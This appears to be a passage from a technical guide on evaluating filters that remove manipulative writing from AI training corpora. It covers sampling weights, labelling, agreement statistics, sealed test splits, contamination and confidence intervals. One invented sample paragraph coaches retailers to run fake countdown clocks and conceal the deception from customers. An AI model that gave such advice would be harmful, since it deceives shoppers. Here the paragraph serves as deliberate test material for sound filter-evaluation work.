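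A filter's error rate can differ greatly between languages. *MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the HateCheck sentences to ten more languages and tested one model on all ten. The model had received no hate-speech training in Arabic or Polish. It caught similar shares of plain dehumanising statements in the two languages, 92.9% in Arabic and 87.9% in Polish, but it wrongly flagged 89.7% of the Arabic sentences that quoted hate speech to denounce it, compared with 38.6% of the Polish ones. An error rate for English warnings may therefore be a poor guide to warnings in other languages. Native speakers adapted the test sentences instead of translating them literally, to keep them realistic. A team testing a filter on web pages can go further by collecting warnings that people originally wrote in each language.

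No team could fill every combination of publisher, length, date and language. It is enough to set a rough quota for each feature separately.

Quotas make some documents more likely to enter the sample than others, so the team must record each document's chance of selection. Suppose the corpus contains 9,000 short warnings and 1,000 long ones. The team draws 90 of the short ones, a chance of 1 in 100, and 100 of the long ones, a chance of 1 in 10. The filter removes 9 of the short warnings and 40 of the long ones. That is 49 out of 190, or about 26%, but the figure is much too high for the corpus, where long warnings are rare. To correct it, the team counts each document in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

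estimated false-positive rate = Σ(dᵢ / pᵢ) ÷ Σ(1 / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the chance of selecting document i, and dᵢ is 1 if the filter removes the document and 0 if it keeps it. Each short warning stands for 100 documents and each long one for 10, so the estimate is (900 + 400) ÷ 10,000, or 13%.

With these weights, a team can select high-scoring documents more often and find more errors with the same amount of labelling. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined this kind of selection with strata and proved that the estimate is unbiased under mild conditions. In a test on a handwritten-digit classifier that was wrong about 1% of the time, their method's average squared error with 100 labels was about a ninth of that from random sampling. The gain depends on how well the scores predict mistakes. On a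 small breast cancer dataset, selecting by score without strata did slightly worse than random sampling.

The method requires every document to have some chance of selection. In a mined set, some documents have no chance, and no weighting can make up for their absence. Selecting documents by one scorer's results also gives less precise estimates for other scorers, so a team comparing several scorers should avoid it.

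### A matched pair

Each hard negative needs a matched positive, its manipulative counterpart. The following invented paragraph warns shoppers about false urgency.

> False urgency is one of the most common techniques in online retail. A shop displays a countdown clock beside an offer that has no end date, and visitors who would otherwise compare prices buy at once. Research on scarcity suggests that this works because people give more weight to an option they expect to lose. Customers can protect themselves by reloading the page. If the clock starts again, the deadline is false and they can take their time.

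Its counterpart recommends the technique in the same professional tone.

> False urgency is one of the most effective techniques in online retail. A shop displays a countdown clock beside an offer that has no real end date, and visitors who would otherwise compare prices buy at once. Research on scarcity suggests this works because people give more weight to an option they expect to lose. Retailers can protect their sales by keeping the clock running when a customer reloads the page. If it restarts, customers will realise the deadline is false and take as long as they like to decide.

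Both paragraphs describe a manipulative tactic, a false deadline, but neither uses it on its own reader. Under the labelling rule, a filter should keep the first because it helps customers recognise the tactic, while the second is manipulative because it coaches retailers to use the tactic and hide it from customers. Neither paragraph calls the tactic wrong or uses an alarmed tone. The first three sentences of each are identical except for one adjective, so a scorer has to take into account who the advice is for.

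If a test set lacks such pairs, a scorer can get full marks just by favouring formal writing. Suppose the set contains 100 warnings in professional prose, and its manipulative documents are 100 scam emails full of capital letters and spelling mistakes. A scorer that removes everything badly written will keep all the warnings and remove all the scams. If the team then adds 100 polished sales manuals that recommend deception, the same scorer will keep them all.

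There is good evidence that the style of a text can affect a corpus filter in this way. In the study of educational-quality filters discussed earlier, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 random web documents in the style of Wikipedia. They told the model to keep all the facts, add none and change the length by no more than 10%. Three filters then scored both versions from 0 to 5. The rewritten versions scored higher on average with all three filters. With FineWeb-Edu, which the researchers examined more closely, average scores rose in all 26 subject areas. The score for a chatty review of a cup of tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76.

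The study's headline figure of about 7% counts documents that originally scored two or lower, failing a threshold of 3, but passed after rewriting. The researchers attribute this figure to FineWeb-Edu in their summary, but in their detailed results they report 6% for FineWeb-Edu, 5% for a second filter and just over 7% for a third, NemoCurator Mixtral. At a threshold of 4, about 1% of the rewritten documents wrongly passed FineWeb-Edu. None of these figures includes documents that originally passed but failed after rewriting. The researchers also warn that the numbers are approximate because the automatic rewriting made some mistakes.

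An educational filter keeps documents with high scores, while a manipulation filter removes them. If formal style lowers a manipulation score, the filter will keep polished manuals for deceiving people and remove warnings in plain or excited language. Nobody has measured this for manipulation, but a team can test for it by writing four versions of a paragraph:

| | Formal style | Chatty style |
|---|---|---|
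| Warns customers about the false clock | Keep | Keep |
| Recommends the false clock to shops | Remove | Remove |

A scorer that responds to style will give similar scores within each column, and one that responds to the author's advice will give similar scores within each row.

For the pairs, the team can report contrast consistency, a measure that Gardner and colleagues proposed. The team should still report the false-positive rate and recall separately, because a failed pair does not show whether the scorer removed the warning or kept the manual.

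Long articles and textbook chapters are hard to edit in this way, so the team should look for a real manipulative document with the same subject and format and about the same length, and have a person confirm the match. Real counterparts take time to find and never match exactly, but they contain no editor's habits that a scorer could learn. Whether edited or real, the matched positives are deliberately difficult, so recall on them will probably be lower than on the manipulative text in the corpus, most of which may be ordinary scams.

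### Real and model-written documents

A language model could write thousands of warnings and sales manuals in an afternoon, and many would look right to a labeller. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) tried this approach in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, using two reading tests that include small edits like those in a matched pair. They improved their instructions to GPT-4 Turbo over many rounds. Researchers who compared the edits generally preferred the model's to the human ones, because the model's followed the guidelines more closely. But the human edits were harder for the models that took the tests, and those models ranked differently on the two versions. A team that checked only whether its model-written pairs were valid could end up with an easy test and choose the wrong scorer.

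The more recent *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a large difference between real and model-written answers when language models marked mathematics. It collected 224 answers from real high-school exams and had language models write another 224 in the role of students. Human experts marked both sets, and four language models then tried to give the same marks. All four did better on the model-written answers. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's mark exactly on 67.6% of those, but on only 37.7% of the real ones. A second person who marked 50 of the real answers gave the same mark as the first 82% of the time, so people could mark them fairly consistently.

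Changing the surface style of the answers did not close the gap. The researchers found that the models' mistakes fell into a few regular patterns, while the students' mistakes were much more varied. The size of the gap does not carry over from algebra to scam warnings, but its direction is worrying and agrees with the Anthropic researchers' experience with synthetic questions about weapons.

There is a further risk if the scorer is related to the model that wrote the test documents. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that language models judging other models' answers favour models trained on data from the judge itself, a model it was derived from, a model derived from it, or another model in the same family. A manipulation scorer does a different job, but it might also classify text from related models more easily.

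The false-positive rate for each stratum should therefore come only from real documents. A model can help draft the edited half of a pair if the model comes from a different family than the scorer and a person rewrites the draft. The team should mark these texts as partly synthetic and report results on them separately.

### Labelling

The labellers should include people who know the subject, such as a fraud investigator or a marketing teacher. They should come from more than one profession, because a fraud investigator may see criminal intent in a sales manual that a marketing teacher considers normal. They all need to practise applying the labelling rule on documents outside the set.

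Labellers agree much more often when they have detailed written guidelines. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, asked three groups of 20 people to label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The first group gave their personal opinions, the second applied detailed guidelines, and the third received only a short definition of hate speech. On average, two members of the second group agreed on 94% of the tweets, compared with 74% in the first group and 73% in the third. A one-sentence definition of manipulation would probably not improve agreement either, so the labellers need the four questions of the labelling rule, with worked examples of difficult documents.

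At least two people should label every document independently, without seeing each other's answers, the scorer's result or the stratum in which the team expects to place the document. The two documents in a pair should go to different people, or to the same person days apart. A labeller who saw both together could look for the difference between them, which a scorer that receives one document at a time can't do.

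The team then measures how often the labellers agree. A simple percentage can mislead, because two people who label nearly everything "keep" will agree most of the time even if they pay no attention. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of documents on which the two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

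Suppose two people label 100 documents and agree on 90, and each labels 80 of them "keep" and 20 "manipulative". By chance they would both choose "keep" for 64% of the documents (0.8 × 0.8) and "manipulative" for 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so pₑ is 0.68 and kappa is about 0.69. Now suppose they again agree on 90, but each labels only 5 documents "manipulative", which means they never gave that label to the same document. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, and kappa is slightly below zero. The team should therefore calculate kappa on a mixture of protective and manipulative documents, because it would mean very little for a batch containing only police warnings.

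In the tweet experiment, a similar statistic was 0.78 for the group with detailed guidelines, 0.20 for the group that gave personal opinions and 0.15 for the group with the short definition. A team working with web pages can reasonably aim for the 0.77 reached by Mendu and colleagues, who used a slightly different measure.

A third person then reviews the passages that the labellers marked in each document they disagreed on. Sometimes one labeller has overlooked a sentence, and the third person can correct the label. In other cases the rule does not cover the document, so the team has to amend the rule and check every earlier document that the change could affect. If careful readers still disagree after that, the document is contested. The team should keep the original labels and calculate kappa from those, since labels revised after discussion don't show how well the labellers agreed independently.

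Researchers have either removed disputed items from their test sets or kept them. For HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues had five people label each of 3,901 sentences. On 22 sentences, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. The researchers dropped those and every other sentence made from the same templates, 173 in all. For the multilingual version, Röttger and colleagues kept every sentence, because a review found that most of the disagreement came from labellers who had failed to apply the guidelines. They published every individual label and marked the sentences where the majority disagreed with the intended one. The second approach suits a manipulation test set better, because the filter will also have to classify disputed documents in the corpus.

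If the team saved money by having another classifier provide the second label, the "correct" labels would depend heavily on which classifier it chose. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared four classifiers that detect harmful text and found that most pairs had a kappa below 0.20, with a maximum of 0.384. Such low agreement does not show which classifier is right.

A large language model may not be a safe substitute either. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had students rate 100 documents using the same instructions as a Llama model, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower on the five-point scale. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the usual difference may be smaller. A model can still help flag labels for review, as long as a person makes the decision.

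### A part for tuning and a sealed part

A team building a filter will want to use the test set to improve it. The team might try several prompts, look at the warnings each one removes, and choose the prompt and threshold with the best results. The error rate on those documents will then be lower than the filter's true error rate on new ones, because the team chose the prompt and threshold partly for results that were due to chance.

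Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 100 warnings, and every prompt would remove 10% of all such warnings in the corpus. If the prompts' mistakes are independent, there is about a 70% chance that at least one prompt removes five or fewer of the 100. The team would choose that prompt and report a false-positive rate of 5% or less, at most half the true rate. Real prompts tend to fail on the same documents, which reduces this underestimate, but rewording a prompt to fix particular mistakes increases it.

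The team should divide the set in two, tune on one part as often as it likes, and seal the other until the filter, its prompt and its threshold are final. It should split the set by publisher, so that all the warnings from one police force go into the same part, along with their matched positives and any pages that quote the same scam script. Otherwise, a filter adapted to one agency's layout could do well on the sealed part for that reason alone.

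Recent work on leaked test questions suggests that even this may not be enough. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) split a reasoning test called MuSR at random and trained a model, Olmo 3, on copies of one half. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half it had never seen. Reworded copies raised accuracy as much as exact ones. Accuracy on a related test did not improve, but this is weak evidence because the model scored close to chance on that test. On two other tests, there were also gains on unseen questions, but they were smaller. A model can probably learn patterns specific to a test, which both halves share.

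The same could happen to a manipulation scorer trained on the tuning part. If one editor wrote all the matched positives, the scorer might learn to recognise that editor's phrases and do very well on the sealed pairs. Different people should therefore write the edited texts for the two parts. Collecting the sealed part separately, from new publishers and a later crawl, would be better still.

Someone outside the filtering team should hold the sealed documents and their labels and record each time anyone uses them. If the filter fails the final check and the team changes it in response, the sealed documents have become tuning material, and the team needs new ones before it can claim that the filter passes.

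If test documents leak into the scorer's training data, they can make the set unreliable without anyone noticing. Xu and colleagues checked 24 widely used tests for leakage by cutting each question into overlapping 50-character strings and searching for them in web text. They called a question "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings appeared there, and "suspicious" if between 20% and 80% did. By their measure, up to 40% of SQuAD, a well-known reading test, had leaked into web crawls.

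This check needs some adjustment for real web pages, because a web search will find nearly all of them. A language model whose pretraining data included a police warning has not necessarily learned how anyone labelled it. The team must rule out that the scorer's labelled training examples included the warning, or that its developers trained it on a published copy of the test set. The edited halves of the pairs help detect the second problem, because their exact wording should appear nowhere on the web, so finding one in a crawl means the set has leaked.

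A clean result does not prove that the set is safe. Spiesberger and colleagues used reworded copies of programming problems to test the standard methods for removing test questions from training data, and no single method caught more than 6.5% of the copies. The best protection is to keep the sealed part off the web and replace it regularly.

### The record that accompanies the set

Much of this work is wasted unless each document has its own written entry, such as this invented one for a scam warning.

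| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | Publisher, web address, date of the crawl, and the exact text that the scorer receives |
| How the team found it | Source list and phrase search; 3 copies, 1 kept |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 20 |
| Stratum and features | Scam warning; 640 words; Polish; 2025 |
| Matched positive | Number 0412, which a person edited from this document |
| First labels | Labeller A: keep. Labeller B: manipulative |
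| Final label | Keep; B had overlooked the last paragraph |
| Part | Tuning |
| Licence | Publisher's copyright; the team may not republish the text |
| Version | Added in 1.0; label corrected in 1.1 |

The record for the whole set should include the labelling rule, the agreement figures for each stratum, the number of contested documents and the log of every use of the sealed part. It should also describe the labellers. HateCheck came with a statement about its labellers' training and background, and with the labels for all the sentences, including the dropped ones. Outsiders can use such details to judge, for example, whether labellers who investigate fraud might have been too suspicious of sales manuals.

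Licences limit which documents a team can share. The team can usually republish a free textbook chapter whose licence permits copying, but not a newspaper investigation. For the investigation, it can publish the web address, the crawl date and a digital fingerprint of the text, so that other researchers can retrieve the page from an archive and check that they have the same version. The team should release the tuning part with all its labels where licences allow, and describe the sealed part without releasing its documents.

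The set needs version numbers because it will change as the team corrects labels, removes documents at a publisher's request and replaces sealed ones. If a filter wrongly removes 6% of warnings in version 1.0 and its successor wrongly removes 4% in version 1.1, the improvement may come entirely from changes to the set. The team would have to run both filters on the same version to find out.

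## What a false-positive rate on the test set says about the corpus

A team may find that a filter removes 40% of the protective writing in its test set. The team can't tell from this figure alone how much the filter will wrongly remove from the corpus, because almost everything in a corpus is neither manipulative nor protective. It also needs the filter's error rate on ordinary text and an estimate of how common each kind of writing is.

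### Adding up the strata

Let Fₖ(t) be the false-positive rate of stratum k at threshold t, meaning the share of its documents that score t or more. If the corpus contains Nₖ documents of that kind, and one further stratum holds all the ordinary text, the false-positive rate for the whole corpus is

F(t) = Σ wₖ Fₖ(t), where wₖ = Nₖ ÷ Σ Nⱼ

The corpus rate is therefore an average of the strata's rates, weighted by each stratum's share wₖ of the documents that the filter should keep. Raising the threshold can lower the rates but does not change the weights.

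The following corpus of 1 billion documents is invented, and for simplicity it treats protective writing as a single stratum.

| Kind of document | Number | Share removed | Number removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 5 million | 90% | 4,500,000 |
| Protective | 2 million | 40% | 800,000 |
| Everything else | 993 million | 0.1% | 993,000 |

The filter wrongly removes 1,793,000 of the 995 million documents it should keep, an overall false-positive rate of about 0.18%. Its precision is 4,500,000 ÷ 6,293,000, or about 72%, and its recall is 90%. A developer who saw only these figures might well approve the filter, although it deleted 800,000 of the 2 million pieces of protective writing. Deleting all 2 million would raise the overall rate to only 0.3%.

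A single rate for all protective writing can hide the loss of one kind in the same way. Suppose ethics cases make up 1% of the 2 million documents and a filter removes 40% of every kind. If the filter started removing every ethics case, the combined rate would rise only to 40.6%.

The opposite mistake is to treat the rate on a hard test set as the rate for the corpus. This filter would have a false-positive rate of about 20% on a set of 500 protective documents and 500 ordinary ones. Applying that rate to the 995 million documents worth keeping would predict a loss of about 200 million, more than 100 times the actual loss.

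If the corpus contained 1 million manipulative documents instead of 5 million, the same filter would remove 900,000 of them and still wrongly remove about 1.8 million other documents, so its precision would be 33%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in estimating what share of views on Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, goes to posts that break the rules. When that share is 0.1%, a labeller with a 0.1% false-positive rate produces about as many false detections as true ones.

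The false-positive rate on ordinary text also matters, because ordinary documents make up more than half of those wrongly removed from the invented corpus, but a rate this low is hard to measure. In a random sample of 1,000 ordinary documents, a filter with a true rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of making no mistakes, which gives an estimate of zero, and a 26% chance of making two or more, which gives an estimate at least double the true rate. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) works through the same problem for an error rate of one in a million and a sample of a million. It selects likely false positives more often, then corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

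### Estimating how common each kind of writing is

A team has to estimate the weights because it can't take them from the shares that Mendu and colleagues measured for other harms. It could label a random sample of documents, but a sample of 10,000 from the invented corpus would contain only about 20 pieces of protective writing. With exactly 20, the 95% confidence interval for their share of the corpus would run from about 0.12% to 0.31%, or 1.2 million to 3.1 million documents. Dividing those 20 documents among five strata would leave some strata with one or none.

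A cheap classifier can count protective documents across the whole corpus, but its own mistakes distort the count. Dobi and colleagues use a standard correction:

true share = (m − f) ÷ (r − f)

Here m is the share of all documents that the classifier labels protective, r is the share of protective documents that it finds, and f is the share of other documents that it wrongly labels protective. If m is 0.26%, r is 80% and f is 0.1%, the true share of protective documents is about 0.2%. If f is 0.15% instead, the true share is about 0.14%. Because the result depends so heavily on f, people have to check many documents that are not protective. For the same reason, Dobi and colleagues plan the size of their human-checked samples around harmless posts.

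A third approach is to give likely documents a higher chance of selection and correct for it with the inverse weighting described earlier. Pinterest's system does this every day. Leaving out the number of views, it makes each item's chance of selection proportional to

sᵞ + ε

where s is a risk score from another model, γ controls how strongly the sample favours high scores, and ε is a small constant that gives every item some chance of selection. A team could replace the risk score with one for how likely a document is to be about manipulation, and use one sample to estimate the shares of all the strata.

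In production, selecting items by score and views gave Pinterest samples with 6 to 11.4 times the share of rule-breaking items that selecting by views alone did. But selection can favour high scores too strongly. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, setting γ to 1 made the confidence interval about 46% narrower than ignoring the scores did. With γ at 4, a fifth of the sample was rule-breaking, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because a few items that were unlikely to be selected had very large weights and dominated the estimate.

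When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the intervals became up to 63% wider. That is reassuring, because scores for unusual kinds of writing are often poor. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) warns that many neural networks give unreliable confidence scores, particularly those trained on rare categories. It also notes that the ideal selection plan depends on the quantity the tester wants to estimate, so any real plan involves some guesswork.

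### Reweighting a mined sample

A team that selected its test documents with a scorer may be able to correct for the selection if it knows how it was done. For example, a corpus might contain 100,000 scam warnings, 5,000 of which got high scores from an old scorer. The team labelled a random 200 of those 5,000, and the new filter removes 150 of the 200, or 75%, so it would probably remove about 3,750 of the high-scoring warnings. The team has no results for the other 95,000, so the false-positive rate for all the warnings could be anywhere from about 4% to 99%.

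The team then draws 300 of the 95,000 at random, and the filter removes 6 of them.

| Old scorer's result | Warnings in corpus | Labelled | Removed | Each one stands for | Estimated removals in corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 5,000 | 200 | 150 | 25 | 3,750 |
| Other | 95,000 | 300 | 6 | about 317 | 1,900 |

The estimated false-positive rate is 5,650 ÷ 100,000, or about 5.7%. Without the weights it would be 156 ÷ 500, or 31%. A third of the estimated removals come from six documents, so the team should label more of the low-scoring warnings if it can.

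Unequal weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. A rough measure of this is the effective sample size, which Dobi and colleagues show on their dashboards:

effective sample size = (Σaᵢ)² ÷ Σaᵢ²

where aᵢ is the weight of document i. For the 500 warnings it is about 331. Dobi and colleagues also watch the number of rule-breaking items in the sample, because a good effective sample size does not guarantee enough of them.

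The correction is exact only if the team knows every document's chance of selection. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) explains that estimating these chances adds error. A team that collected examples by browsing, or stopped recording its searches halfway through, can only guess at the chances, so it needs a new sample to measure the rate.

### How many documents a claim needs

Suppose the filter removes none of the sampled documents in a stratum. The true rate could still be above zero, and simple algebra gives an upper limit. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of no mistakes on n independent documents is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 5% and 59 documents, that chance is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A team that sees no mistakes on 59 documents can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. In general, to show that the rate is below p₀ with a chance α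 of being wrong, the team needs

n ≥ ln α ÷ ln(1 − p₀)

With α at 5%, the formula gives a sample size of 59 documents for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the formula for small drug trials in which no patient has suffered a side effect, and warns against inferring from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. The same sample sizes appear in *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019), because the probability calculation is the same.

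Existing test sets are small by this standard. Mendu and colleagues had 59 pages that discussed hate or violence without promoting it, and only 29 that discussed illegal activities without promoting them. A filter that kept all 29 could still have a false-positive rate of nearly 10% on such pages.

The team needs more documents per stratum if it wants to report a limit for each of five strata and be 95% confident that all five are right. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so with independent samples the chance that at least one is too low could reach 23%. A simple solution is to allow each limit only a 1% chance, which keeps the combined chance at or below 5%. Setting α to 1% in the formula gives 459 documents per stratum for a limit of 1%, or 2,295 altogether.

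The team could use samples of 299 per stratum if it made only one decision, approving the filter only if the filter made no mistakes in any stratum. A filter with a true false-positive rate of 1% or more in even one stratum would then have less than a 5% chance of approval. But if the team wants to report that four strata are safe and the fifth is not, it needs the larger samples.

Requiring no mistakes at all will reject many good filters. One with a true rate of 0.2% in a stratum has only a 55% chance of getting through 299 documents without an error. With five such strata of 459 documents each, its chance is about 1%. A team can allow a few mistakes by labelling more documents:

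| Mistakes allowed | Documents needed to show a rate below 5% | Documents needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

These numbers are for one stratum at 95% confidence. With 773 documents and three mistakes allowed, a filter with a true rate of 0.2% would pass about 93% of the time. The team must choose a row before it sees the results. If it starts with 59 documents and adds more each time the filter fails, a bad filter gets several chances to pass by luck.

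### When the filter makes some mistakes

A team that finds k mistakes in n documents can calculate an exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval. The upper limit U is the rate at which k or fewer mistakes would have a probability of 2.5%:

Σ C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summing from i = 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i documents from n. The lower limit is the rate at which k or more mistakes would have a 2.5% probability, or zero if there were no mistakes. Standard statistical software can calculate both limits.

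If the filter removes 40 of 100 protective documents in the test set, the exact 95% confidence interval for the removal rate runs from about 30% to 50%. The filter could therefore remove anywhere from about 600,000 to 1 million of the 2 million protective documents in the invented corpus, even if the 2 million figure were exact.

Many researchers use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution (the bell curve). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this formula works badly for small test sets, and they recommend the Wilson interval, which is almost as easy to calculate, or a Bayesian alternative. The three 95% intervals below are for a stratum of 60 documents.

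| Method | No mistakes | 3 mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.5% to 10.5% |
| Wilson | 0% to 6.0% | 1.7% to 13.7% |
| Exact | 0% to 6.0% | 1.0% to 13.9% |

The normal approximation gives an impossible negative rate in one case and complete certainty in the other. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 test items. The 6.0% upper limits are higher than the 5% limit for 59 documents because their intervals allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the sample-size formula puts the whole 5% at the upper end.

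Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. That is a good reason to use the Wilson interval when comparing two filters. The exact interval seems better for claiming that the loss of protective writing is below some limit, because its extra width makes it less likely to understate the loss.

Bootstrapping, another popular method, repeatedly draws new samples from the results and measures how much the rate varies. If the original sample contains no mistakes, neither will any of the new ones, so the interval again has zero width. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested many methods in simulations and warns against bootstrapping with fewer than 100 items.

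### Documents from the same publisher

All these calculations assume that the documents are independent, but warnings from the same police force often have the same layout and wording. A filter that keeps one will probably keep the others. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect. If each publisher supplies b documents and ρ is the correlation between the filter's results on two documents from the same publisher, then

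effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

If a test set contains 300 warnings, ten from each of 30 publishers, and the filter's decisions on warnings from the same publisher have a correlation of 0.3, the set provides about as much information as 81 independent warnings. If the filter keeps all 300, the upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3.6%, compared with 1% for 300 independent warnings. If the filter always treated a publisher's ten warnings alike, the set would be equivalent to 30 independent warnings and the limit would be 9.5%.

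When the filter makes no mistakes, every result is the same, so the team can't estimate the correlation from them. It can lower the threshold until the filter makes mistakes and see whether they occur at the same few publishers, though the correlation at the real threshold may be different. If there are enough publishers, the team can avoid the problem by taking only one document from each. Bowyer and colleagues found that a standard adjustment for grouped questions still gave unreliable intervals with small samples, so a more elaborate formula can't make up for having too few publishers.

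### Wrong labels

Wrong labels can make the measured rate too high or too low. It will be too high if some manipulative documents are labeled "keep". Suppose 1% of the documents in a stratum are mislabeled this way, and the filter removes 90% of those. Even a filter that never removed a protective document would then have a measured false-positive rate of 0.9%, and about a 7% chance of processing 299 documents without an apparent mistake. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore requires almost perfect labels.

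The measured false-positive rate will be too low if labellers mistake protective documents for manipulative ones, because those documents drop out of the stratum. They are probably the ones that most resemble scams, which the filter is also likely to remove. Suppose labellers wrongly call the ten hardest warnings in a stratum of 100 manipulative. If the filter removes eight of those ten and two of the other 90, its true false-positive rate is 10%, but the team measures 2.2%.

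If a team rechecks only the documents that a filter seems to have removed by mistake, its corrections can lower the measured false-positive rate but never raise it. The team should also recheck a random sample of the other documents, including those labelled manipulative. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) estimates the share of wrong labels in existing datasets by relabelling a subset and calculating an exact confidence interval. If experts found three wrong labels in a random sample of 150 documents, for example, the 95% interval would run from about 0.4% to 5.7%.

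A language model can help label large samples if people measure its bias. Suppose a model labels 10,000 documents that the filter removed and marks 20% as wrongly removed. People then label a random 400 of these documents and mark 28% as wrongly removed, while the model marked 20% of the same 400. Adding the difference of eight percentage points to the model's overall rate gives an estimate of 28%, which puts the filter's precision at 72%.

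Arawjo recommends a more refined version of this correction, called prediction-powered inference, which gives the model's labels less weight when they predict human labels poorly. The correction is still needed when the model and people agree well. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a real model had "substantial agreement" with human raters, but its uncorrected scores showed a convincing but false difference.

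### Long documents

As explained earlier, a filter that removes a whole document because of one high-scoring piece makes more mistakes on long documents. For a harmless document with L passages, each with an independent chance q of a false flag, the chance of removal is 1 − (1 − q)ᴸ. With q at 1%:

| Passages | Chance of wrongful removal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

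A textbook chapter of around 8,000 words would be 100 passages at the 500-character length that Mendu and colleagues used for Perspective. To keep the chapter's chance of removal at 1%, the developer would need a false-flag rate of about one passage in 10,000.

The filter can remove far fewer chapters when its mistakes are clustered. If it flagged half the passages in 2% of chapters and none in the rest, it would still flag 1% of all passages but would remove only 2% of chapters. The same per-passage rate can therefore produce very different losses, so the team has to run the filter on complete documents of realistic length to measure them.

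A developer could instead delete only the flagged passages. If the filter's mistakes were independent, the 100-passage chapter would then lose one passage on average. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) went further and filtered individual tokens, trying to stop models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. They trained models after removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens, either as single tokens or as whole documents. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering left models better at biology than document filtering did.

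The result supports smaller deletions, but medical terms are easier to separate from their surroundings than manipulation is. A filter that deleted the scam script from a fraud agency's page would leave a warning with no example. One version of Rathi and Radford's method left the unwanted tokens visible as context but did not train the model to predict them. This would at least keep the warning readable during training.

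When a filter removes whole documents, the share of text it removes may be very different from the share of documents. For example, suppose a stratum contains 900 warnings of 300 words each and 100 textbook chapters of 9,000 words each. If the filter removes 18 warnings and 50 chapters, it removes 6.8% of the documents but about 39% of the words.

The rate by documents is the better guide to how many separate works the filter has removed, while the rate by words is closer to how much training text the developer has lost. The team can calculate both from the same sample. For the rate by words, it multiplies each document's weight by its length:

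false-positive rate by words = Σ(Lᵢdᵢ / pᵢ) ÷ Σ(Lᵢ / pᵢ)

Lᵢ is the number of words in document i, pᵢ is its chance of selection, and dᵢ is 1 if the filter removes it and 0 otherwise. Dobi and colleagues use the same formula with views in place of words, so posts with more views count for more.

The rate by words is usually less precise, because a few long documents account for much of it. If the 1,000 documents in the example were a random sample from a larger stratum, their effective sample size for the rate by words would be only about 167. A team can make this rate more reliable by sampling more of the long documents.

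## What a model loses when critical writing is removed

Raising a filter's threshold to protect scam warnings also lets more manipulative documents into the corpus. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if a model learns something from the warnings that it would otherwise lack. Protective writing made up only 0.2% of the invented corpus of 1 billion documents, so a developer could reasonably ask whether losing it would make any difference.

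The argument for keeping it has three premises:

1. Protective writing teaches a model to recognise manipulation and to associate it with disapproval.
2. The rest of the corpus does not teach this well enough to make up for the loss.
3. Later training does not restore what the model has missed.

If all three are true, a filter that removes most protective writing will leave a model worse at spotting scams and perhaps more likely to manipulate people. Nobody appears to have tested this by training models. The available evidence comes from experiments with toxic language, medical text and discussion of AI.

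### Learning to recognise manipulation

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) removed web pages that Perspective scored as toxic and trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on the rest. Heavier filtering made the models less likely to write toxic text but also worse at identifying it. The models that identified toxic text best on every test were trained on a corpus with its least toxic pages removed.

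The experiment can't show which pages caused the difference. Perspective had flagged most of HateCheck's denouncements of hate speech, so the filter probably removed some critical writing along with the abuse. But the models may have learned to recognise abuse mainly from the abusive pages.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that training on toxic text can also make a model easier to correct. They trained versions of a small open model, Olmo-1B, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then tried to make each version less toxic, using methods including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes, and preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one set of prompts.

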